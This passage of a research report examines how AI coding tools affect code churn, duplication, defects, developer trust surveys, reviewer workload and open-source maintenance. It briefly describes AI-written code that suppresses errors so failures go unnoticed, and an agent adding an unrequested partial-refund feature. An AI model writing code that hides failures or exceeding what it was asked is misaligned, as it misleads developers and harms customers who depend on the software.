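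A team that wants to measure how carefully it checks agent-written code could count discarded attempts as well as pull requests, and record whether someone other than the person who prompted the agent read each merged change. It could also plant a few faults and count how many of them reviewers catch, as the experiments on review did.

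## Code churn, duplication and defects in repository histories

If reviewers merge code without examining it properly, somebody may have to rewrite it later. Repositories record every change, so researchers can measure how much new code developers soon rewrite, how much of it duplicates existing code, and how often merged changes turn out to be faulty.

### Counting churn, copies and moves

Suppose the developer at the online shop adds five lines that calculate a refund. What she does next determines how an analyst counts them.

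| What she does next | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Changes two of the five lines nine days later | Churn of 40% |
| Copies all five lines into the gift-card code | One duplicated block of five lines |
| Cuts the five lines out and pastes them into a shared function that both parts of the shop use | Five moved lines |

Harding (2024) defines churn as the percentage of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. He runs GitClear, which sells software for analysing code changes. GitClear's latest report counts a duplicate when five or more consecutive meaningful lines repeat. SonarQube, a tool that other researchers use, usually requires ten statements or 100 tokens (names, numbers and symbols), so it would probably ignore the copied refund lines. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of reuse because developers often move code to share it.

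None of the three is a fault in itself. She might have changed the two lines because the shop changed its refund policy.

### GitClear's reports

Harding's first report covered 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and projected that churn would double in 2024 from its 2021 level. The next report covered 211 million lines. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. GitClear also lists press coverage saying that duplicated blocks became eight times as frequent in 2024. The share of copied lines roughly doubled, so the size of the increase depends considerably on whether blocks or lines are counted.

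The newest report, written with GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication rose 81% from "pre-AI times" and that moved code fell 70%. Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell 74%. Harding, who had once projected that churn would double, told LeadDev he was encouraged that it had risen "only somewhat".

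These reports mostly compare calendar years, and much besides AI changed in those years. GitClear's mix of projects may have changed too. For example, copies might make up 10% of changes in old projects and 20% in new ones. If new projects then grew from a fifth of the data to four-fifths, the average would rise from 12% to 18%, even if every developer worked as before.

The share of moved code can also fall while developers move as much code as before. Suppose they move 25 of every 100 lines they change. If an AI tool then helps them add another 150 lines, they have moved 25 of 250, and the share has dropped from 25% to 10%, about as much as in GitClear's data.

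AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of all commits in the newest data. If all commits were the same size and the other three-quarters hadn't changed, the AI-assisted ones would need more than four times the earlier level of duplication to raise overall duplication by 81%. AI-assisted commits may be much larger or more repetitive, or GitClear may have missed many of them, but causes other than AI could also have contributed. The "pre-AI" baseline is also doubtful because the data start in 2023, and Copilot had been on general sale since mid-2022.

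GitClear measured individual AI use for a study in January 2026, using records from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Heavy users produced four to ten times as much durable code as non-users and nine times as much churn, so their churn per durable line was somewhere between slightly lower than non-users' and a little over double. GitClear acknowledges that the gap between the groups partly reflects who uses AI most. It estimates elsewhere that the median developer's productivity rose only 9% from 2022 to 2025. In the study, GitClear also offers readers the same data about their own teams, so it has a commercial reason to make churn and duplication look worth measuring.

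### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It dated adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025. The study followed the projects until August 2025 and used difference-in-differences with the Borusyak method.

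| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | Gain only in the first two months |
| Commits | +2.6%, not significant | Gain only in the first two months |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30.3% | Persisted |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Persisted |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant | No clear effect |

Static analysis checks code for possible bugs, security holes and maintenance problems without running it, and some of its warnings are false alarms. The complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow. The interval around the duplication estimate is about −2% to +17%, so this better-controlled study gives little support to GitClear's most dramatic trend. However, some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would hide part of any effect those tools share with Cursor.

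Warnings and complexity are totals for a whole project, and a larger project usually has more of both. A second model accounted for codebase size and tracked how speed, size and quality affected one another from month to month. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. Most of the deterioration therefore seems to have come from there being more code, and a smaller part from code that was harder to follow.

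He and colleagues argue that this build-up later slowed the projects down. But by their model's coefficients, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added the following month by about 22%, while using Cursor nearly triples them. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel that gain. They accept that the build-up can't explain why the gain disappeared within two months, and suggest that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The projects were still adding code faster in months when somebody was editing the Cursor settings.

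Half of these projects had three contributors or fewer, so many probably had nobody to review the code. A company with compulsory review might have caught some of the extra complexity, but its reviewers would have had to spend more time.

### Who does the extra maintenance

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for that effect in 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub's preview of Copilot in June 2021 officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C#, from July 2020 to July 2022.

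Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines and received 4.3% more pull requests. Developers also made 2.4% more follow-up commits to their open pull requests, adjusted for the number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues call this rework a sign of technical debt, shortcuts that make later work harder. But developers made these corrections before the merge, so they could equally be a sign that reviewers were keeping debt out of the project.

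Among 1,699 contributors, the quarter who had been most active before the preview made 19% fewer commits afterwards and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. The extra reviewing was modest, at about ten pull requests a year for each core contributor.

Some of the shift in commits could have happened without Copilot, because people who are unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, and unusually quiet people tend to become busier. A comparison with equally busy people who use other programming languages would remove this effect, but the published equations use a single monthly trend for everyone. The rise in reviewing is harder to explain this way, because busy contributors should also review less the next year. The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot, and the preview offered only autocomplete.

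A follow-up by Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, covers a newer tool, GitHub's AI reviewer, which arrived in 2025. They report that maintainers reviewed people's pull requests faster after adopting it, but that the number of pull requests rose sharply at first. People's contributions later declined while bots' contributions stayed high, and the bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge. Maintainers can therefore end up with more work, even if each review is quicker, when the tool attracts more contributions.

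### How long agents' code lasts

Researchers who study agents' pull requests know where the code came from, which GitClear did not, and can follow individual lines after the merge. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects from the AIDev dataset. They analyzed Devin separately from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot.

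*Will It Survive?* (2026), the group's first paper, found that developers or agents had modified 9.6% of human-written lines, 8.3% of lines from supervised agents and 12.0% of Devin's lines within two weeks of the merge. These percentages give every pull request equal weight. On this measure, which is close to GitClear's, agents' code wasn't much shorter-lived than people's.

For longer periods, researchers use a hazard ratio:

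*HR* = (rate at which agents' lines are modified) ÷ (rate at which people's lines are modified)

Each rate covers only lines that nobody has yet modified. In the first paper, the ratio within the same projects was 0.76 for supervised agents, so their lines were modified about a quarter less often at any given time. The ratio for Devin was 0.95, which is too close to 1 to count as a difference.

Other researchers have reached different answers, so Rahman and colleagues tested how much depends on the method. They repeated the analysis in 44 ways for each type of agent:

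| | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' code lasts longer | 24 | 1 |
| No significant difference | 19 | 40 |
| Agents' code lasts less long | 1 | 3 |

One Devin pull request contained 42% of all Devin's lines, and hardly any of those lines changed afterwards. In comparisons across projects, Devin's ratio was therefore 0.90 with every line counted equally but 1.19 with every pull request counted equally. The results depended just as much on whether each line was counted as separate evidence. A team that reformats 10,000 lines in one commit has made one decision, so counting each line separately makes the result look far too certain. With lines counted that way, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects found that Devin's code didn't last as long. Only three did after adjustment for lines from the same project changing together.

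The finding for supervised agents is fairly solid, but it mainly concerns Copilot. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human-written code, and the comparison within them could detect only a ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. The study would therefore probably not detect a difference even if Devin's code were modified twice as often as human-written code.

People made 88% of the commits that modified agents' code. A line may also survive because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to risk changing it. Whether a line is rewritten early or survives for a long time is therefore weak evidence of its quality.

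### Defects and incidents

Bug fixes are a more direct sign of problems than rewriting in general. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), Xia and Miller followed code in 182 projects for a year. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, people and agents modified or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones overall, but 49% more often to fix something. Rahman and colleagues also describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a follow-up fix within 30 days.

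After correcting for errors in classifying commits, Rahman and colleagues found that bug fixes made up about a quarter of the changes to both agents' and people's code, which doesn't match Xia and Miller's pattern. They also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. Agents' code then had a 32% lower rate of fixes than people's when keyword rules identified the fixes, and a 37% higher rate when AI models did. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller had checked their classifications against 100 commits and found close agreement, so their 49% result remains a serious finding that needs replication.

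Companies that sell code-checking tools report larger differences. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found 2.74 times as many security vulnerabilities in AI-generated code as in human-written code, according to the blogger Dubach. He also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which 45% of AI-generated code contained a common type of web vulnerability. That figure has no comparison with human-written code. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) reports twice as many security risk violations in AI-generated code, which it says makes up 1.9% of enterprise code in production.

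AI-written code can have more problems while the revert rate stays steady, as it did at the company that doubled its output. This is partly because pull requests there got longer, so each one would contain more problems even if the number per line stayed the same. A reviewer may also flag an unclear name or a missing check, which the author can fix before the merge. Vulnerabilities can remain for years without causing a failure that would prompt a revert.

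Some AI-written code may also hide errors. In GitClear's newest data, code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause became 47% more common. If the shop's payment service stops responding, such code might record a refund of zero and keep running. Because nothing crashes, the developers may not learn of the problem until customers complain.

Failures can also increase while the revert rate stays the same. A company that merges 1,000 pull requests a month and reverts 1% of them has 10 reverts. If it later merges 3,100 a month and still reverts 1%, it has 31. Each change is as safe as before, but customers may experience about three times as many faults.

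There is less evidence on incidents. LeadDev cites the 2024 report from DORA, Google's annual research on software teams, which associated each 25% increase in AI use with 7.2% more instability in software delivery. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also be changing their products faster for other reasons, which could explain some of the instability. *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), from the vendor Faros, claims that incidents are accelerating among Faros customers. DX, another vendor, says that quality is improving at some companies and getting worse at others. If so, an industry average would describe few of them well.

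### When rewriting and copying are cheap

Some churn may be sensible. If a first version that once took a day to write now takes ten minutes, a developer can build it to find out what she needs and then replace it. The heavy AI users in GitClear's data may have been doing this, since they also produced much more code that lasted.

Copying can be sensible too. A shared function saves repetition, but a change made for gift cards can then break ordinary refunds. With separate copies, a developer can change one without affecting the other. A rough rule is that copying costs less when

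*n*(*d* + *pL*) < *s*

where *s* is the time needed to create a shared function, *n* is the number of later changes, *d* is the extra time each change takes because there is a second copy, *p* is the chance of forgetting that copy, and *L* is the time lost when that happens.

Suppose a shared function takes an hour to create, and the refund rules will change four times. If each change takes five extra minutes and nobody forgets the second copy, copying adds 20 minutes of work and is the better choice. But if developers forget it one time in ten and each mistake takes five hours to sort out, copying adds 140 minutes on average. An AI agent can make the extra edits in very little time, which reduces *d*, but that matters little unless the agent also finds every copy, and someone still has to check that it did.

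Code that is quick to generate may still take long to review. If it is later replaced, a colleague who reads both versions properly has to do two reviews. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) argues that AI tools also need good code to work safely and effectively, so a messy codebase could make the next rewrite harder. He and colleagues concede, however, that complexity scores were designed for human-written code and may penalise code that is easy for a machine to check. *Echoes of AI* found no clear penalty when developers extended AI-assisted code, although that trial covered only one later change.

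The disagreement is about the difficulty of later changes, which annual totals of churn and duplication don't measure. Researchers could prepare two versions of one program, one with duplicated code and one with shared functions, and randomly assign developers using agents to make the same series of changes to one or the other. They would need to record how often someone failed to update a copy, how long review took and how many faults got through. For churn, they could check whether developers replaced the original code before a colleague reviewed it or after customers started using it.

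## Use of AI coding tools and trust in them, in developer surveys

Repository histories record which code developers kept, but not whether they read it first or trusted the tool that wrote it. Developers can report both in surveys. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has run the longest series of surveys on this subject. After its 2025 survey, it announced that trust in AI was at an all-time low even though more developers were using it (Stack Overflow, 2025).

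### Four years of Stack Overflow's survey

The 2023 figures come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) and TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey*. Most of the others come from Stack Overflow's published results in its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 90,000 | About 65,000 | About 49,000 | 30,903 |
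| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | 42% | 43% | 33% | New question |
| Distrust it | 6% "highly" | 30% | 46% | New question |
| View AI tools favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |

The 83% is everyone except the 17.2% who, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, don't use AI tools. Until 2025, the survey asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the 2026 survey asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and had people tick the kinds they used. Because the question changed, the increase from 79% to 83% is only approximate, but the earlier rise is far too large to doubt.

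Respondents to Stack Overflow's developer survey choose to take part, and most hear of it through the site. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited the site less for simple questions. Developers who have replaced it with an AI tool are less likely to see the survey, so the results may understate both use of AI tools and trust in them. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its archive of answers to AI companies as a way to make their models more trustworthy.

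### Whether trust kept falling

Trust hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, so the fall happened between 2024 and 2025. The wording can't explain it, because in both of those years the survey asked how much respondents trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work. The 2024 results also include a neutral option, "neither trust nor distrust", which 27% chose, although Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that a neutral option was introduced in 2025 and shifted some answers.

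A change in who answered the trust question is a better explanation. In 2024, about 37,600 people said they used AI tools and 37,302 answered the trust question, so Stack Overflow apparently asked only users. In 2025, about 26,400 people said they used AI tools but 33,244 answered the trust question, so about 6,800 of those who answered, or one in five, apparently did not use AI tools.

If all 6,800 non-users distrusted AI, then 41% of users trusted it and 32% distrusted it, almost the same as in 2024. Under the less extreme assumption that 70% of non-users distrusted AI and 10% trusted it, both figures for users would be 39%. Trust among users may well have fallen, but probably by much less than the published ten points. The share with a "very unfavourable" view of AI tools rose from 1.2% to 9.6% in the same year, which also looks more like people who avoid the tools entering the sample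 than users suddenly changing their minds.

In 2026, Stack Overflow dropped the word "accuracy" from its question about trust in AI and offered new answer choices. Of 14,304 respondents, 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, 16% for many tasks but not important decisions, and 7% for many tasks including important decisions. The remaining 12% didn't trust it for most tasks.

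Stack Overflow adds up the first four answers and reports that trust rose to 87% from 31% a year earlier. The two figures aren't comparable because the answer choices changed. A developer who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 because she has to check everything could choose "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind, so the survey can't show whether trust rose or continued to fall.

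The question about favourable views changed less, but it has the same problem with who answered. In 2026, only 74 people answered the trust question by saying they were unsure or didn't use AI tools, so most non-users seem to have skipped this part of the survey or never seen it. About as many people answered the question about favourable views as the trust question. The 62% with favourable views in 2026 may therefore be more comparable with the 72% from 2024, when the question apparently went to people who used AI or planned to, than with the 60% from 2025. On that comparison, users' views have become somewhat less favourable over two years.

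### Why people use tools they don't trust

A developer can save time with a tool that is often wrong. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Prompting an agent and checking its result takes 15 minutes, and half the time the result is wrong and needs another 40 minutes of repairs. The average is 35 minutes, so the agent saves her time even though she is right not to trust it. If prompting and checking took 45 minutes, the average would be 65 minutes, and doing the task by hand would be faster.

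In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 66% of respondents said they had been frustrated by AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Among respondents who used agents, 69% agreed that agents had made them more productive, but only 38% agreed that they had improved the quality of their code.

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, found a similar mix in its 2026 survey of 28,945 developers. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster, while 58% of developers said they needed more time to review AI output and 42% said they needed more time to correct or rewrite it. Those who reported coding faster may be wrong, as the developers in METR's first trial were, but believing that a tool saves time is enough reason to keep using it.

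Some developers use AI because they feel pressure from employers or the wider industry. Atlassian, which sells the task tracker Jira, surveyed 1,155 developers and 405 managers in 2026. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* reports that 60% of the developers said their organisation treated AI use as a sign of productivity, and 41% sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt others expected it. Marc Backes, a software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), said his manager wasn't pushing him to use AI, but he would be left behind in the industry if he didn't keep up.

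Still, 87% of the developers in Atlassian's survey said AI helped them deliver faster. Developers who use AI more than necessary may also have reasons to use it besides being told to. Pressure may better explain why developers use AI on unsuitable tasks than why they use it at all.

A third possible explanation, that people lose trust as they get to know the tools, doesn't fit the surveys, in which frequent users are less distrustful than occasional ones. In a smaller survey from February 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) found that lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI for 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users. Stack Overflow designed that survey with OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. In the main 2026 survey, 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% overall.

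This doesn't rule out the explanation, because developers who lose trust may stop using the tools every day, which would leave mostly satisfied daily users. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same developers for several years, but Stack Overflow's survey includes whoever responds.

Average trust among users can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 62 of 100 developers use AI and 43% of them trust it. If another 17 start using it because their colleagues do, and 20% of those 17 trust it, trust among all users drops to 38%.

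Programming experience may matter more than experience with the tools. In the JetBrains survey, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions as better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. The more experienced developers may notice more of the tool's mistakes, or they may write better code themselves.

### What developers say about checking

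Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* gives figures from Sonar's survey of 1,149 developers. In the survey, 4% fully trusted AI-generated code to work correctly and 61% said it often looked correct but wasn't reliable, yet only 48% fully agreed that they always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells software that looks for faults in code, so it gains if companies worry about AI-written code.

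The 96% who don't fully trust AI-generated code include people who trust it nearly all the time. The 52% who didn't fully agree that they always check the code before committing it may have agreed in part, and some may check it after committing but before opening a pull request. Even so, about half didn't fully agree that they always check, although a careful developer would want to say so.

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, had 377 respondents in its 2026 survey. Inc. Russia reports that 82% of them said staff manually checked most or all AI-generated code. But 58% said they understood only the code's general intent and not every detail, and another 11% said they mainly checked whether it ran and passed its tests. If everyone answered both questions, at least 40% of respondents said both that most or all code was checked manually and that people understood only its general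 intent.

"Manual checking" can mean anything from tracing every branch of a function to scrolling through it. Only 26% of respondents were confident that they understood AI-generated code as well as they understood code written by people.

TestMu AI, which sells software testing services, reports that 81% of respondents had merged AI-written code they didn't fully understand, according to TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*. That would include anyone who had done so even once. There is no comparable figure for code written by colleagues, which reviewers at Microsoft also struggled to understand long before AI tools. TestMu AI also found that 29% of teams that used one AI model to judge another's code shipped code they didn't understand, compared with 15% of teams that didn't. This may be because teams with more AI-written code have more need for automated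 review.

### More time spent, but on more code

Several surveys have found that checking AI output takes longer than it used to. BairesDev, a company that hires out developers, surveyed 705 of them in August 2026. According to Inc. Russia's report on the survey, 67% spent more time checking AI output than a year earlier, and 52% spent more time fixing its mistakes. Over the same year, the share who used AI for at least half their code rose from 12% to 42%.

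Developers can spend more time on review and still check each change less carefully than before. If a developer's tools produce three times as much code and she spends twice as long reviewing it, each line gets a third less of her time. None of these surveys measured both the amount of code and the time spent reviewing it, so they can't show whether review time is growing as fast as the amount of code.

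Estimates of how often review holds up delivery depend heavily on how the question is worded, and people tend to agree with statements presented to them in surveys. In GitLab's survey, 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck to reviewing and validating code, while 45% of LeadDev's respondents named code review as the main obstacle to releasing software on time. Among LeadDev's respondents, 38% said that review had become slower since their company adopted AI, and 25% said it had become faster.

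### AI use and unstable delivery

In DORA's 2024 report, survey respondents who said they used AI more also tended to describe a less stable delivery process. This association doesn't show that AI-written code caused the instability.

DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that the 2025 survey asked whether people used AI at work and for roughly how many months. The first question is becoming less useful as almost everyone comes to answer yes. In Atlassian's survey, 95% of developers said their organisation actively used AI in engineering. If almost every team uses AI, researchers have few non-users to compare with users and have to rely on vaguer answers about how much people use it.

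### Stated and actual checking

Records of what people did suggest less careful checking than their survey answers do. At the company that doubled its output, about a third of pull requests went unreviewed by April 2026, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The surveys covered different people doing different work, so the comparison can't show how much respondents exaggerate.

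Some exaggeration is likely, though, because reading code before accepting it is part of a developer's job, and few people like to admit to skipping it. Developers who click through requests out of habit may also not notice that they have stopped reading. LeadDev's question also covered other people's behaviour, and a manager may know her team's review policy better than she knows whether the team follows it.

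Developers can more easily give an accurate answer about one recent change than about what they always do. Google's reviewers, for example, said whether comments on their latest change had found a bug. Researchers could also compare developers' answers with their review records, as Ziegler and colleagues compared answers about productivity with Copilot's logs. But many companies would have little data for such a comparison. In LeadDev's survey, 24% said their company didn't track any measure of how well review worked, and only 22% said it counted the defects found after release.

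## What reviewers and maintainers say about the load

Most of the surveys above asked developers about the AI tools they use themselves. Three studies from 2026 asked developers about the code that colleagues and strangers send them to review.

### Reviewers at one large company

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. They don't name the company, but it is presumably Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work and the fourth was an intern. They chose most interviewees for their heavy review loads and invited a random sample of recent reviewers to the survey. The median respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week.

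Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared their reviews now with their reviews then.

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
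| Code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| Code didn't follow conventions | 33% | 34% |
| Same kinds of mistakes appeared repeatedly | 24% | 32% |
| Description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

All the differences are statistically significant except those for testing and conventions. Fifty-six percent found it harder to keep up with reviews than before, and 22% found it easier. That is plausible, given that the load per reviewer doubled at the company that doubled its output.

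Respondents answered from memory, and each row is based on only 242 to 317 people. Only 9% of those invited took part, and people fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond. But respondents also said that descriptions had improved, which is unlikely to come from people who only wanted to complain.

In another part of the survey, 78% of a different group of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. An AI tool could help with each review even as larger and more frequent pull requests leave reviewers less time for each one. Respondents could also be overestimating the benefit, since reviewers in Tufano's experiment found no more of the serious issues with an AI review than without one.

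### Code that its author can't explain

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks an agent to fix the double refund, and the agent also adds an option for partial refunds. She submits the change without reading it closely. Her reviewer has to work out whether the shop wants partial refunds before he can judge the code. One of Newman's interviewees often asks authors whether they meant to include such additions, and the answer is often no. Another said that when authors are asked why they did something a certain way, they reply that the AI did it and they left it like that.

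In 2013, Microsoft's reviewers often asked the author why a change was needed. Now the author may pass that question to an AI agent. One interviewee described trying to coach an AI tool through the author, but said it eventually failed. Better descriptions don't fully solve this, because AI-written ones often leave out why the author made the change, according to interviewees.

Reviewers also used to rely partly on the author's record to decide how closely to read a change. One interviewee said every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's. Suppose a reviewer has 100 pull requests, 80 of them from colleagues she trusts. If she spends ten minutes on each of those and 40 on each of the other 20, she needs about 27 hours. If she can no longer tell which colleagues have read their agents' code and spends 40 minutes on every pull request, she needs about 67 hours. Counts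 of pull requests per reviewer would not show this increase.

Reviewers without those hours may read less closely. One interviewee said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another recalled an AI-written fix that solved the original problem, but the team noticed only after the merge that it would have disrupted how nearly everyone viewed their mail.

The survey supports only part of this account. Interviewees complained that code authors ignored their comments and repeated mistakes, but survey respondents said both happened less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads encounter these problems more often. Some interviewees also worked on old code, where AI tools more easily miss important context.

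### Why AI review didn't go with an easier load

Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much respondents used AI for review or saw its comments. None was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (correlation 0.16).

The busiest reviewers have the most reason to try AI review, so higher reported difficulty among its users isn't evidence that it fails. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews. Suppose busy reviewers would rate their difficulty at 8 out of 10 without AI, others would rate theirs at 5, and AI lowers the rating by one point. If only the busy reviewers use it, they report 7 and the others report 5, so the users appear worse off even though the tool helped them.

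There were also few non-users to compare with, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review. Many of these users still struggled to keep up, so AI review hasn't removed the problem. More than half of those who answered said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

### What reviewers find helpful

Newman's respondents each chose the two most helpful changes to how their teams worked. The most common choice (27%) was expecting authors to review their own work, by hand or with an AI tool, before submitting it. The next was giving reviewers more context about what the author intended (26%), followed by writing down unwritten knowledge about the codebase (19%), management encouragement of review (16%) and requiring a pull request to be ready before anyone reviews it (15%).

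The ranking partly reflects which strategies people had tried. Only 11% chose blocking pull requests above a certain size, but just 18% had used this approach or seen it used, compared with 41% for self-review. The survey also measured opinions rather than how many faults reviewers caught.

Self-review moves effort from the reviewer to the author, so it may not reduce the total work. It can still save time if the author discards a bad change before a colleague reads it. These strategies all depend on people continuing to review code, which a few teams now forbid.

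### Who pays for an unexplained change

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* examines how reviewers decide whether an AI-written pull request is worth their time. It surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, recruited through LinkedIn and from open-source projects, some of which receive pull requests from agents. Of these practitioners, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and about the same share said the number of pull requests to review had risen.

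Participants rated how likely they were to accept a change that had passed its tests without asking for further explanation. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganised code, same behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
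| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap is largest for reorganised code, where the author claims that the program behaves exactly as before and tests can't fully confirm it. For security-sensitive code, nearly everyone wanted an explanation, whoever wrote it. The differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and its wording drew attention to human explanation.

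Most participants didn't reject AI-written code outright, but 65% put off reviewing it if the description was vague or generic, and 51% did so if the change was very large and not divided into parts. When they suspected that a newcomer had submitted an AI tool's output with little effort, 56% would ask for signs that the person understood it, and only 13% would close the submission if it looked unedited.

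They judged newcomers mainly by their behavior during the review. A professional response to feedback highly influenced 82% of them, while an active GitHub profile highly influenced 23%. This fits what Newman's interviewees said about reputation. Anyone can use an agent to write a polished change, but an author who can answer questions about it probably understands it.

One survey participant objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The survey didn't measure how often this happens, but the objection shows why reviewers care about an author's effort. An author who has checked and explained the code leaves reviewers less work.

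### Open-source maintainers

A company can tell its employees to check their agents' code, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, often deal with strangers. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, published a report on AI and open source on October 20, 2026. It is based on a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

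Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", or 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) describes these pull requests as both low-quality and AI-generated. Help Net Security describes them as low-quality or AI-generated, which could include good AI-written changes. There are no comparable estimates from before AI tools, and RedMonk, an analyst firm, points out that open-source projects have always received poor contributions.

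In a survey reported in ITmedia's *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」 疲弊するメンテナンス現場に生じた“摩擦”* (2026), 59% of maintainers had seen more contributions since generative AI became widespread, rising to 69% in large projects. In large projects, 64% said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, and burnout had replaced code quality as maintainers' main concern. Yet AI users in the survey said the tools cut their review time by more than 40%. Both findings can be true if many more pull requests are waiting.

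In the survey, 61% of contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it thoroughly before submitting it, and only 5% reported little or no review. Maintainers could still be right about low-quality submissions. If 95 careful contributors open one pull request each and five careless ones open six each, about a quarter of the pull requests are careless. Careless contributors are also less likely to answer a survey about their habits.

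### How projects have responded

Carter reports that 35% of projects have a policy that permits AI-assisted contributions and 10% ban them. Another 23% plan to write a policy, and 32% have no policy and don't plan to write one. About three-quarters of existing policies require contributors to disclose AI use, and the same share make contributors responsible for reviewing and testing their code.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises an earlier study by Hora and Robbes, which found AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. That is a smaller share than in the Linux Foundation's survey, which may have attracted people from projects already worried about AI. More projects may also have adopted policies since the earlier study.

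Some projects ask contributors to disclose AI use. Nesbitt's *OSS Is Going Just Great* dates a proposal for AI guidelines in the Linux kernel to November 2025, and the kernel now asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model. Disclosure depends on honesty, and about one in five contributors surveyed by the Linux Foundation never mention that they used AI.

Others limit what they accept. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request in November 2025. By March 2026, the drawing tool tldraw was automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders. LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* (February 2026) listed GitHub among those reconsidering their rules. GitHub has since let projects turn off pull requests altogether, according to Geerling's *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*.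 Geerling has seen AI slop increase in the more than 300 projects he manages.

The data-transfer tool curl used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counted two AI slop submissions in 2023, six in 2024 and 37 in 2025, according to LeadDev. Each took time to investigate, even if the flaw didn't exist. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026.

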